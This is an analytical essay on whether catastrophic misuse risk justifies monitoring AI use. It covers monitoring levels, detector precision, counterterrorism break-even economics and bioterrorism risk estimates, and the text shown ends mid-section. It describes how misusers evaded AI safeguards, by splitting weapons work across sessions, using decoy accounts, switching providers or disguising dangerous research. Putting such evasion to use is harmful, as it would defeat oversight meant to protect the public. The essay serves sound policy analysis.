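# When the risk of rare catastrophic misuse justifies monitoring everyone's use of AI

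## What monitoring of AI use is and what has to be decided

Companies that run AI systems over the internet can see what users type and what the systems reply. Monitoring AI use means checking these exchanges, with software or human readers, to find people who want help with something harmful and prevent them from getting it. Companies monitor for many reasons, including fraud and child abuse material. The rarest case, and the hardest to reason about, is a user who wants help killing people on a very large scale.

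OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December the company put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that this figure may count some people more than once, since one person can have several accounts and devices. Perhaps a handful of these people would use AI for mass murder, and in a given year there may be none. A would-be attacker signs up the same way a nursing student does and may ask some of the same questions, so a provider that wants to find the attacker has to check everyone, including the student. When is that worth doing, and how far should it go?

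### How a provider monitors its users

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The company first trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It then monitors use to catch requests the models fail to refuse, and to identify people whose conversations suggest danger, however the model responded.

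In the first step, software automatically checks what users write and how they behave for signs of misuse. Some of this software uses classifiers, AI programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible weapons request". Simpler methods include blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When the software finds such signs, it flags the conversation or the account.

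A trained employee then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because the software may detect a worrying phrase but not what the user meant by it. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case up for closer study. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes all of the person's accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists milder responses, such as warnings and limits on sharing. Users can appeal.

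Staff investigate a small number of cases further, judging the level of risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If they see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) quotes an earlier, more tentative version of the policy, which said the company "may refer" such a case. OpenAI now makes these reports regularly, with more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this figure came without a count of the users or conversations involved.

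OpenAI wrote this procedure with shootings, bombings and threats against individuals in mind. The word "imminent" fits a shooting better than a biological weapons project, which could take many months and might never look imminent.

### Five levels of monitoring

Providers and governments can choose among several levels of monitoring, which differ greatly in what they expose about people who have done nothing wrong.

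| Level | What happens | What someone can learn about an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated blocking | Software checks each exchange and can stop it. No person reads it and the provider keeps nothing. | Nothing. |
| 2. Human review | The provider keeps flagged conversations. Its staff read them and may ban the account. | Nothing, unless the software flags the user by mistake. Then a stranger reads that conversation and what surrounds it. |
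| 3. Retention and identity | The provider keeps all conversations for a period and ties them to a verified person. Providers may share bans with each other. | Anyone who gets into the store, with permission or without, can read everything a named person wrote in that period. |
| 4. Reporting | The provider passes some cases to the authorities, by choice or because the law requires it. | The police learn the identity and the words of people whom the provider wrongly judged dangerous. |
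| 5. State access | The law requires providers to scan or record all use and gives the state access without individual suspicion. | Officials can look up anyone. |

Real programmes mix these levels. OpenAI's procedure combines automatic checks with Levels 2 and 4, and a chat service that shows people their old conversations already stores them for reasons unrelated to safety. The levels are still useful for working out what each further step adds.

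Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a clear example of Level 1 in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When someone asks its Fable 5 model about a safeguarded area of biology, a classifier sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. The rerouting by itself is Level 1, whatever else the company does with flagged requests. Nobody has to read the request, but the user gets a weaker answer. At launch the classifier caught almost every biology question, including questions about lab results and symptoms, and Anthropic accepted this because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut these reroutings by about 85% in the company's tests, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted. An older Anthropic system also uses classifiers in real time, to block a narrow class of information about chemical,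 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic pairs it with "offline" classification, which checks exchanges afterwards. That part goes beyond Level 1 because somebody has to keep the text.

At Level 2, the people whose privacy is at stake are those whose material is flagged. OpenAI describes this arrangement in its account of how it combats child sexual abuse, saying that its experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

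The argument for Level 3 starts from how capable people hide misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A group in Russia that was building a drone swarm held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Software that checks each exchange separately and keeps no record of it will struggle to detect people like these. De Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that banned users can also move to another company's model or spread their requests over several. This is the case for telling other providers about them.

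Parts of Level 3 already exist. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to demand a government identity document and a selfie from some users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a more systematic scheme for biological AI tools, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and monitor their transactions for suspicious patterns.

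Level 4 is already subject to a legal duty in one field. American law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, but not to look for it. De Mello Barreto explains that this distinction has helped the law survive in court, where judges have held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". He also sees a weakness in the law, which is that a company required to report what it finds may decide to look less.

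Banking is again the nearest comparison for Level 5, but bank monitoring is less extensive. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of customers and transactions and report larger transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. Under Level 5, the government would not need legal process. The monitoring would also cover much more revealing material, since de Mello Barreto observes that conversations with an AI system can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships in a way that bank records do not.

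### The terms of the calculation

*Expected harm* is the probability of an event in a year multiplied by the damage if it happens. If an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies.

*Uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's chance of carrying out an attack. If a lone biologist has one chance in a thousand of making a working weapon without AI and three in a thousand with it, the uplift is two in a thousand. Companies use the word more loosely. Anthropic's September report on misuse uses it to mean how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it, while the company's post on Fable 5 ties it to capabilities that a malicious person could not find anywhere else. When a writer says that a model gives "significant uplift", it helps to check which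 meaning they intend.

The other terms describe how well a detector works. To illustrate them all, suppose that ten out of a billion users are planning an attack.

- The *base rate* is the share of the screened population that is a real threat: here, one in 100 million.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real threats that the detector flags. If it flags nine of the ten, its sensitivity is 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless people whom it flags. If it flags one harmless user in 10,000, about 100,000 innocent people end up on the list.
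- *Precision* is the share of flags that point to a real threat. Nine attackers on a list of roughly 100,000 names make a precision of about one in 11,000.

The detector in the example is good by ordinary standards, yet almost everyone it flags is innocent. The consequences for them depend on the level. A false positive at Level 1 means someone doesn't get a good answer to a question about vaccines, while one at Level 4 can lead to a visit from the police.

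A real case shows how hard some of these numbers are to obtain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had one of its models review every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

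The software found dangerous-looking text, but hardly any of it came from people who looked dangerous. Its precision at catching attackers was at or near zero, though there may have been no attackers to catch. Its sensitivity can't be calculated from this exercise, because there is no record of any attacker the model missed. Contractors are also far more likely than the general public to write alarming things as part of their jobs.

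Intent is also hard to infer from text because legitimate biological research can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic, which gives both examples, adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

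### What counts as catastrophic

For this calculation, a misuse is catastrophic if it causes harm on the scale of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths or a prolonged failure of infrastructure such as a power grid. De Mello Barreto similarly distinguishes deadly pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure from crimes such as fraud and copyright infringement. Anthropic's policy framework for regulating AI developers also prioritizes biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. Its priorities include loss of control over AI systems too, but that is a different problem because monitoring users does little about a system that misbehaves unprompted.

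By this standard, most of the misuse that companies find is ordinary, however serious. Anthropic's September report covers scams, spyware, propaganda and a break-in at an airline, where intruders got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A single shooting is ordinary misuse too, though the word sounds cold for a murder. The distinction matters because it affects what anyone can know. Fraud and shootings happen often and leave victims, police files and court records, so researchers can count them, and a provider that tightens its monitoring can hope to see whether the count goes down.

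Nobody can do that for an AI-assisted epidemic, because there has not been one. The evidence is indirect and comes from tests of what models can do, expert judgement, the history of attacks without AI, and attempts that stopped early. Anthropic found some of these attempts, and WDBO (2026) reported that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. A request for help in making a virus more harmful is a reason for concern, but it is still far from an outbreak, and the number of such requests cannot be converted into a probability of one. A year without an attack also proves little, because there would probably have been no attack with or without monitoring.

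The boundary is blurred for cyberattacks. The skills that get a criminal into a company's customer database may also get someone into the controls of a power station. One of the extortion groups in Anthropic's report claimed that it could alter the charging current of car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Attacks of this kind predate today's AI models. De Mello Barreto cites the Triton malware of 2017, whose makers tried to disable safety mechanisms at petrochemical plants in the Middle East.

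It matters which side of the line a case falls on, because a system justified by the risk of a pandemic will also turn up fraudsters, drug dealers and people in distress. Finding them may be a benefit, but a separate one that needs its own argument. De Mello Barreto suggests that a law could forbid the authorities from using the collected data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even when they come across other offences.

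### Four quantities

The decision needs four numbers, or at least defensible ranges for them. The first is the probability that a catastrophic attack happens in a given year with today's safeguards in place. The second is the harm it would do. The third is the risk reduction, the share of the expected harm that a monitoring measure would remove. The fourth is the measure's total burden, which includes the provider's spending on staff and computers, lost privacy, lost use of the system and the damage that mistakes do to innocent people. A measure breaks even when the first three numbers, multiplied together, equal the fourth.

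Each monitoring measure has to be judged separately, by how much it reduces risk and what burden it adds. If a provider already blocks dangerous biology questions and reviews flagged accounts, the case for identity checks depends on the attackers they would stop whom the existing safeguards would miss. A large total danger isn't enough to justify the checks. A provider can also monitor some users or subjects more closely than others. Closely monitoring virology questions but not recipes or tax returns would be much less burdensome than monitoring everything, and might reduce risk almost as much.

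Some of the four quantities are also harder to measure than others. A provider can count how many harmless requests its classifier blocks. Researchers can ask people what they would give up to keep their conversations private, and can test a detector on staff who pretend to be attackers, though real attackers may behave differently. There is no comparable test for the yearly probability of an event that has never happened, and the estimated benefit of monitoring is proportional to that probability.

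## The break-even test from counterterrorism economics

The United States government faced a similar decision after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11). The attacks had killed about 3,000 people, nobody knew how likely another attack on that scale was, and the government could spend almost any amount on trying to prevent one. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University and the libertarian Cato Institute, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, studied whether the extra spending was worth it and mostly concluded that it wasn't. Their method is useful even to people who disagree with them, because it shows how large a danger would have to be to justify the cost of a given measure.

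### How the test works

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, use the same four quantities, and write the yearly benefit of a security measure as:

benefit = *p* × *L* × *R*

Here *p* is the probability of a successful attack in a year without the measure, *L* is the loss from that attack, and *R* is the risk reduction. The measure is worth having if the benefit is greater than its yearly cost, *C*. If attacks are frequent, *p* is the number expected in a year and can be more than one.

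A measure can reduce risk by making harm less likely or less severe. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, give the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where a warning sign makes accidents less likely and a crash barrier makes them less harmful. Monitoring AI use, like the sign, mainly makes harm less likely.

An analyst who can't estimate *p* can still work out what it would have to be. At the break-even point the benefit equals the cost, so *p* × *L* × *R* = *C*. Dividing both sides by *L* × *R* gives:

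*p* = *C* ÷ (*L* × *R*)

The analyst then only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below the break-even figure, which is often much easier than estimating the true figure itself.

By 2009, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before 9/11, after inflation. This was made up of $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the older security measures and a more watchful public removed 50% of the risk by themselves, and that the new money removed another 45%. They meant this to be generous to the new spending, since governments tend to adopt the cheapest effective measures first. For a small attack, like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, they assumed a loss of $100 million. The break-even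 point is then:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

A total of 1,667 attacks a year is more than four a day. The 2011 paper mistakenly says that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667. A 45% risk reduction would stop 750 of them, and 750 attacks at $100 million each come to $75 billion. The 2014 policy paper gets this right.

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) repeated the calculation for a wider range of attacks, assuming a 50% reduction in risk. The first three columns below are based on their figures, and the last is calculated from those figures.

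| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks that would have to be coming | Attacks the $75 billion would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 3 every 8 years |
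| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

To break even, the spending must stop a number of attacks equal to its cost divided by the loss from one attack. How much the spending reduces the risk determines how many attacks would have to be coming for it to stop that many.

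Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorism in the United States in the twelve years after 9/11, including unsuccessful plots. The attackers killed 19 people. That record gives no reason to expect 300 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston bombing, so only the entries in the bottom half of the table could justify the spending.

Individual measures can still pass the test. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If this removes 90% of the risk, it pays for itself by preventing one attack like 9/11 every 60 years, and Mueller and Stewart accept that some people will find that plausible. They also think strengthened cockpit doors are worth the money but air marshals are not. They cite a study of shopping centres which found that getting people to report suspicious packages cut risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance cut it by 15% and cost far more.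 Likewise, automated blocking of AI misuse might be well worth its cost even if identity checks for everyone were not.

### Cost per life saved

An older version of the argument uses the cost per life saved. In *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, Stewart and Mueller took the increase in federal spending alone, $32.1 billion a year by 2007, and divided it by the number of lives it might save each year. Most US federal agencies consider $1 million to $10 million a reasonable price for saving a life.

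Terrorists killed an average of 104 people a year in the United States from 1970 to 2001, including the victims of 9/11. Stewart and Mueller's best estimate was that the new spending halved this, saving 52 lives a year at about $617 million each. If the spending had prevented all 104 deaths, each life saved would have cost $309 million. Their most favourable estimate was 500 lives a year, equivalent to preventing one attack on the scale of 9/11 every six years. That lowers the cost to $64 million per life, which is still more than six times the usual maximum.

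Ordinary policing passes the break-even test much more easily. If each life saved is valued at $7 million, the Los Angeles police would justify their $1.3 billion budget by saving about 185 lives a year. The city had some 300 homicides a year and about as many road deaths, and both numbers would plausibly be much higher without any police.

Stewart and Mueller left weapons of mass destruction out of their estimates of lives saved. They reasoned that most of the work against such weapons is policing and controlling dangerous materials, largely abroad, which their spending figure doesn't cover. So the $64 million to $600 million range can't be applied to a programme meant to prevent a man-made epidemic. The method still works, but the number of lives at stake would be very different.

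### How officials go wrong

Mueller and Stewart think the government overspent because officials avoided thinking about probability, for example by focusing on the worst case. Their example in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) is Dick Cheney, then vice president, who said in 2001 that even a 1% chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon had to be pursued as if it were true. Treating 1% as 100% makes the expected harm a hundred times too large. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, the new spending would break even only if there were at least a 3.3% chance every year that al-Qaeda had a bomb and could set it off in the middle of a crowded city.

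A second error is to add numbers that should be multiplied. The Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would attack could score 80 and outrank a minor target that was certain to be hit. Multiplying would give the first target an expected harm of zero.

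Officials also ranked risks without estimating how large any of them were. Terrorists are more likely to strike New York than Columbus, Ohio, but New York is also more likely to be hit by a tsunami, and that alone doesn't justify building a sea wall. Similarly, an AI company that ranks virology questions as the riskiest knows where to look first, but not whether looking is worth the cost. From 1970 to 2012, an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about one in 4 million, including 9/11. By comparison, a review of 132 federal decisions about cancer-causing substances found that regulators never acted on a yearly risk below one in 700,000.

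### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that attacks are rare because the security works. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, asks in *The Assumptions Behind the Assumptions in the War on Terror* whether good policy or luck explains the lack of attacks after 9/11, and how anyone would know.

The formula allows for this, because *p* is the attack rate *without* the measure. Anyone who believes security is stopping many attacks can put in a higher number, but then has to defend it. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, looked for evidence of a higher number in 124 Islamist plots in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. The authorities had stopped 97, but most of the plotters were so inept that, left alone, they might have raised the death toll only from six a year to 12 or perhaps 18. By then the country was spending about $115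 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, which would have had to save nearly 12,000 lives a year to justify the expense. Officials often suggest that there were other, secret plots, but Marc Sageman, who followed terrorist plots from inside the intelligence community, said he had seen no significant one that the government had stopped and kept secret.

I find this reply convincing for bombings and shootings, because Mueller and Stewart's guess could be ten times too low without changing the result. It is weaker for AI misuse, where there are far fewer failed attempts to examine.

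Deterrence is harder to see than a failed plot, since someone who gives up early may leave no trace. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has probably deterred terrorists from attacking military bases and aircraft. But a determined attacker can find an unguarded crowd almost anywhere, so if there were many such people, there would have been far more attacks. They also point out that there were few plots in the months after 9/11, before most of the new security was in place. They conclude that there are very few terrorists in the country to deter.

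This argument depends on attackers having easy alternatives. Someone who wants to start an epidemic and can't get help may have no other way to kill as many people. Deterring that person could prevent much more harm than diverting a gunman from one target to another, unless the person can get the same help from another AI model.

Another objection concerns fear. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, draws on the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox to argue that terrorism threatens public order in a way that household accidents don't, and that this is a real harm beyond the deaths. Mueller and Stewart reply that they already count it. Their $200 billion estimate for 9/11 includes $20 billion for the lives lost and $30 billion for physical damage, and most of the rest is lost economic output. They also doubt that fear changes behaviour for long. About a quarter of Americans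 have told pollsters that 9/11 permanently changed how they live, yet Americans took 354 million domestic overnight leisure trips in 2002, up from 337 million in 2000.

Overreaction is a bigger problem for Mueller and Stewart. The wars that followed 9/11 cost trillions of dollars. If those costs count as part of the loss from an attack, the $75 billion could pay for itself if it helped prevent attacks that would otherwise happen roughly every 30 years. They respond that the cheapest form of counterterrorism is to avoid overreacting. That is good advice for a government, but an AI company can't control how governments would respond to an AI-assisted massacre. If it expects them to overreact, it should include the cost in *L*.

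One very large attack could reverse the result, and this is the objection that matters most for catastrophic AI misuse. Anderson quotes the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff as saying that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong", because terrorism has a heavy tail. Decades of records may not include the kind of attack that does most of the harm.

In Mueller and Stewart's 2011 figures, the result depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack. If the yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack is 1%, the new spending costs $53 billion a year more than it saves. If the chance is 5%, the spending saves $38 billion a year more than it costs. No such attack has happened, so nobody can tell from past cases whether the chance is 1% or 5%.

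They reply that experts have been badly wrong about nuclear terrorism. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard thought an attack on America within ten years was more likely than not, and in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. Neither attack happened. If Garwin had been right, the chance of getting through the next eleven years without an explosion would have been only about 9%, so his figure was probably too high. But at the break-even probability of 3.3% a year, that chance would have been about 69%. The years without an explosion are therefore evidence against Garwin's estimate, but they provide little evidence about whether the spending was worth it.

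Mueller and Stewart's better reply is that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing that attack in particular, by tracking nuclear material and running sting operations against smugglers. By the same reasoning, a small chance of an engineered epidemic might justify close monitoring of virology questions but not a search through everyone's conversations.

### The test for AI monitoring

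The equation can also be solved for the risk reduction, which makes it easier to compare levels of monitoring. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, did this for a proposed rule about travel documents at US land borders. They took the expected yearly loss from a commercial model of terrorism and calculated the "critical risk reduction" that the rule would have to achieve.

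For AI monitoring, let *H* be the expected harm in a year, which is *p* × *L*. Let *N* be the number of users, *b* the burden per user and *F* the provider's yearly running costs. The benefit of the measure is *R* × *H* and its cost is *N* × *b* + *F*. Setting these equal and dividing by *H* gives:

*R* = (*N* × *b* + *F*) ÷ *H*

The required risk reduction equals the number of users times the burden on each, plus running costs, all divided by expected harm. Monitoring is worth having if it reduces risk by more than this. If the required reduction is above 100%, even a perfect detector wouldn't be worth having.

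A provider can take *F* from its own accounts, make a fair estimate of *N*, and estimate part of *b* from counts of blocked requests and surveys about privacy. Mueller and Stewart left lost privacy and time spent in airport queues out of their $75 billion, which didn't change their result because the spending failed the test anyway. A calculation for AI has to include such burdens, since a very small burden multiplied by a billion users may be larger than all the running costs. Burdens can also cause deaths. Airport delays led some Americans to drive instead of flying, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused about 500 extra road deaths a year.

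*H* is harder to estimate. For ordinary terrorism, estimates can draw on attack records and insurance prices. In 2009 the typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, from which Mueller and Stewart infer a yearly chance of attack of less than one in 30,000. The true chance may be higher, because the government had agreed to bear part of insurers' losses. Insurers have no such basis for pricing AI-assisted epidemics. If the true harm is a tenth of the estimate, the measure has to remove ten times as large a share of it to break even.

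*R* and *H* have to refer to the same attacks. If *H* includes biological attacks by people who never use AI, *R* is a share of that total and will be small even if the detector is excellent. If *H* includes only attacks planned with one company's model, *R* can be much larger. It would be a mistake to combine the large *H* from the first case with the large *R* from the second.

The risk reduction and the harm also have to be measured from the same starting point. Mueller and Stewart's 45% was a share of the risk with no security at all. Older measures and public vigilance had already removed half of that risk, so the new spending removed 90% of what was left. Both figures give the same benefit if 45% is multiplied by the harm with no security and 90% by the harm that remained before the new spending. For a further level of AI monitoring, it is simplest to let *H* be the harm that remains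 after the existing safeguards.

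## Estimating the harm from AI-assisted biological attacks

Terrorists using biological weapons killed about nine people between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. A figure for the break-even test therefore has to come from separate estimates, such as how many people could make a dangerous virus and how many of them would want to.

Luca Righetti estimated the harm from one kind of attack in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. In this attack, a group of one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, builds a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The attackers and victims can live anywhere in the world. The model leaves out larger groups, states and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax, so Righetti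 suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

### The six parameters

The model starts with the number of people who could afford equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000. Righetti sorts them into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and everyone else. He takes American population and degree statistics, removes people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. That gives him about 150,000 biologists, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

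Righetti then estimated what share of each group could make a virus about as complex as influenza, given a working laboratory and no interference from the police. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. He settled on 20% of the biologists, 1% of the science graduates and 0.1% of the others. These figures are low partly because most people give up. He estimated that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month's work would last three months, and 8% would last a year. He based this on terrorist plots and a survey, and used studies of dieting and gym membership as a rough check.

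The third parameter is the share of people able to make a virus in a good laboratory who would also get the materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. In one database, individuals who sought biological weapons of any kind obtained them in 10 of 48 cases. Righetti's tables use 65% for the biologists and 26% for the other two groups.

The fourth parameter, the share who would try in a given year, has the least evidence behind it. A search of past cases found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, or 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. For comparison, Americans have tried to assassinate their president at a rate of about 0.1 per million a year. Righetti chose 0.03 per million for science graduates and thinks the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. He used 0.3 per million for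 biologists, who are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work, and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

If an attacker releases a virus, Righetti gives it a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. Scientists can't reliably predict from laboratory results whether a virus will spread among people, so the attacker might pick one that doesn't, and health authorities might contain one that does. The last parameter is the number of deaths from an epidemic, which he estimates from natural pandemics at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

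### From today's AI to a more capable one

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI became much better at helping attackers. In his main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza-like virus within three months. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts would score 7 out of 9.

He makes further assumptions that such a trial would not test. He assumes that AI would double the biologists' success rate in the laboratory and raise the untrained group's tenfold. He also assumes it would double the share of people without a biology doctorate who would try, because an easier attack is more tempting. He leaves the third parameter unchanged, reasoning that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who got that far.

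The last two rows of this table come from multiplying his figures together.

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
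| Would try in a year, AI scenario | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Expected releases a year, baseline | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Expected releases a year, AI scenario | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The baseline row adds up to about 0.008 releases a year. If each has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.16%. The AI scenario adds up to 0.056 releases a year, which gives a probability of 1.1%. Righetti ran simulations that drew each parameter from a range. He reports a probability of 0.15% for the baseline, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, and 1.05% for the AI scenario, with a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13%.

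Repeating this calculation with the summary table in Righetti's report gives a different answer, because the table appears to mislabel the third parameter. It lists 67%, 33% and 33% as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that only 33% of the biologists succeed, and 67% of the others. With those success rates, the baseline is still about 0.17%, because the two errors nearly cancel, but the AI scenario comes out at 2.4%, more than twice the reported figure. A more detailed table later in the report gives 65%, 26% and 26% as rates of *success*, and these reproduce his results. They also imply about 1.1 million people capable of an attack in the AI scenario, close to the 981,000 he reports, while the summary table's label implies 2.8 million.

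### Deaths and dollars

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year in the baseline, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. In the AI scenario, he reports 14,000, with a range of about 1,200 to 305,000. At $8.75 million per life, a value the US government uses, the difference of 12,000 deaths a year comes to $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion.

These death figures are lower than his parameters imply. A 1.05% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out to an average of about 26,000 deaths a year, not 14,000. The figures seem to differ because 14,000 is the median of his simulations, while 2.5 million is roughly an average, which the worst epidemics pull upwards. The break-even test also uses average harm, and multiplying his reported probabilities by 2.5 million gives about 22,500 extra deaths a year, valued at nearly $200 billion.

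The estimate applies an American value of $8.75 million per death to deaths worldwide. Righetti mentions $3 million as a possible global value, which would reduce the total from $100 billion to $36 billion. Economic damage affects the total less, since he estimates it at about $0.6 million per death.

Six biosecurity and biology experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% a year (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%). Their median for deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000, half of Righetti's increase. Among the six experts alone, it rose from 5,000 to only 7,000. All the reviewers had read his draft before answering, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

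For a provider or government deciding whether to monitor AI use, the relevant figure is the 12,000 extra deaths, because monitoring can't stop attackers who don't need AI. If the extra harm amounts to $100 billion a year and a billion people use AI, removing 1% of that harm would be worth $1 billion a year, or $1 per user. Righetti's range for the extra harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion, so the same 1% could be worth between 10 cents and $10 per user. His figures also describe the risk before companies add safeguards, so monitoring would have less harm left to remove.

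### What a larger group of experts predicted

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. The experts thought strong safeguards would bring the risk most of the way back to 0.3%.

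These figures look similar to Righetti's but measure something different. The survey used a higher minimum death toll, but it included laboratory accidents and every kind of attacker.

Righetti, who used the survey for several of his parameters, shows that individual estimates of how many science graduates would try such an attack ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million. He set the highest answers aside as unreasonable and suspected that some people had misread the question. Answers on whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic clustered near yes and near no. When answers differ this much, the median is weak evidence about the real risk, even if it describes the group fairly.

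The participants also misjudged the pace of AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median survey respondent thought no AI would match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The AI evaluator METR (2026) notes that o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities.

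AI's early pass on the test does not show that the risk has risen to 1.5%. A forecaster who expected AI to pass in the 2030s might have read an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every way, including at helping people in a laboratory. The forecast is only as reliable as the link between passing the test and giving that help, which researchers have since tested with o3 itself.

### Trials with real people

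The first studies tested planning. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published the results of an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack. Teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet. The result was reassuring about the models of 2023 but has little bearing on those of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work showing that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, although this doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance.

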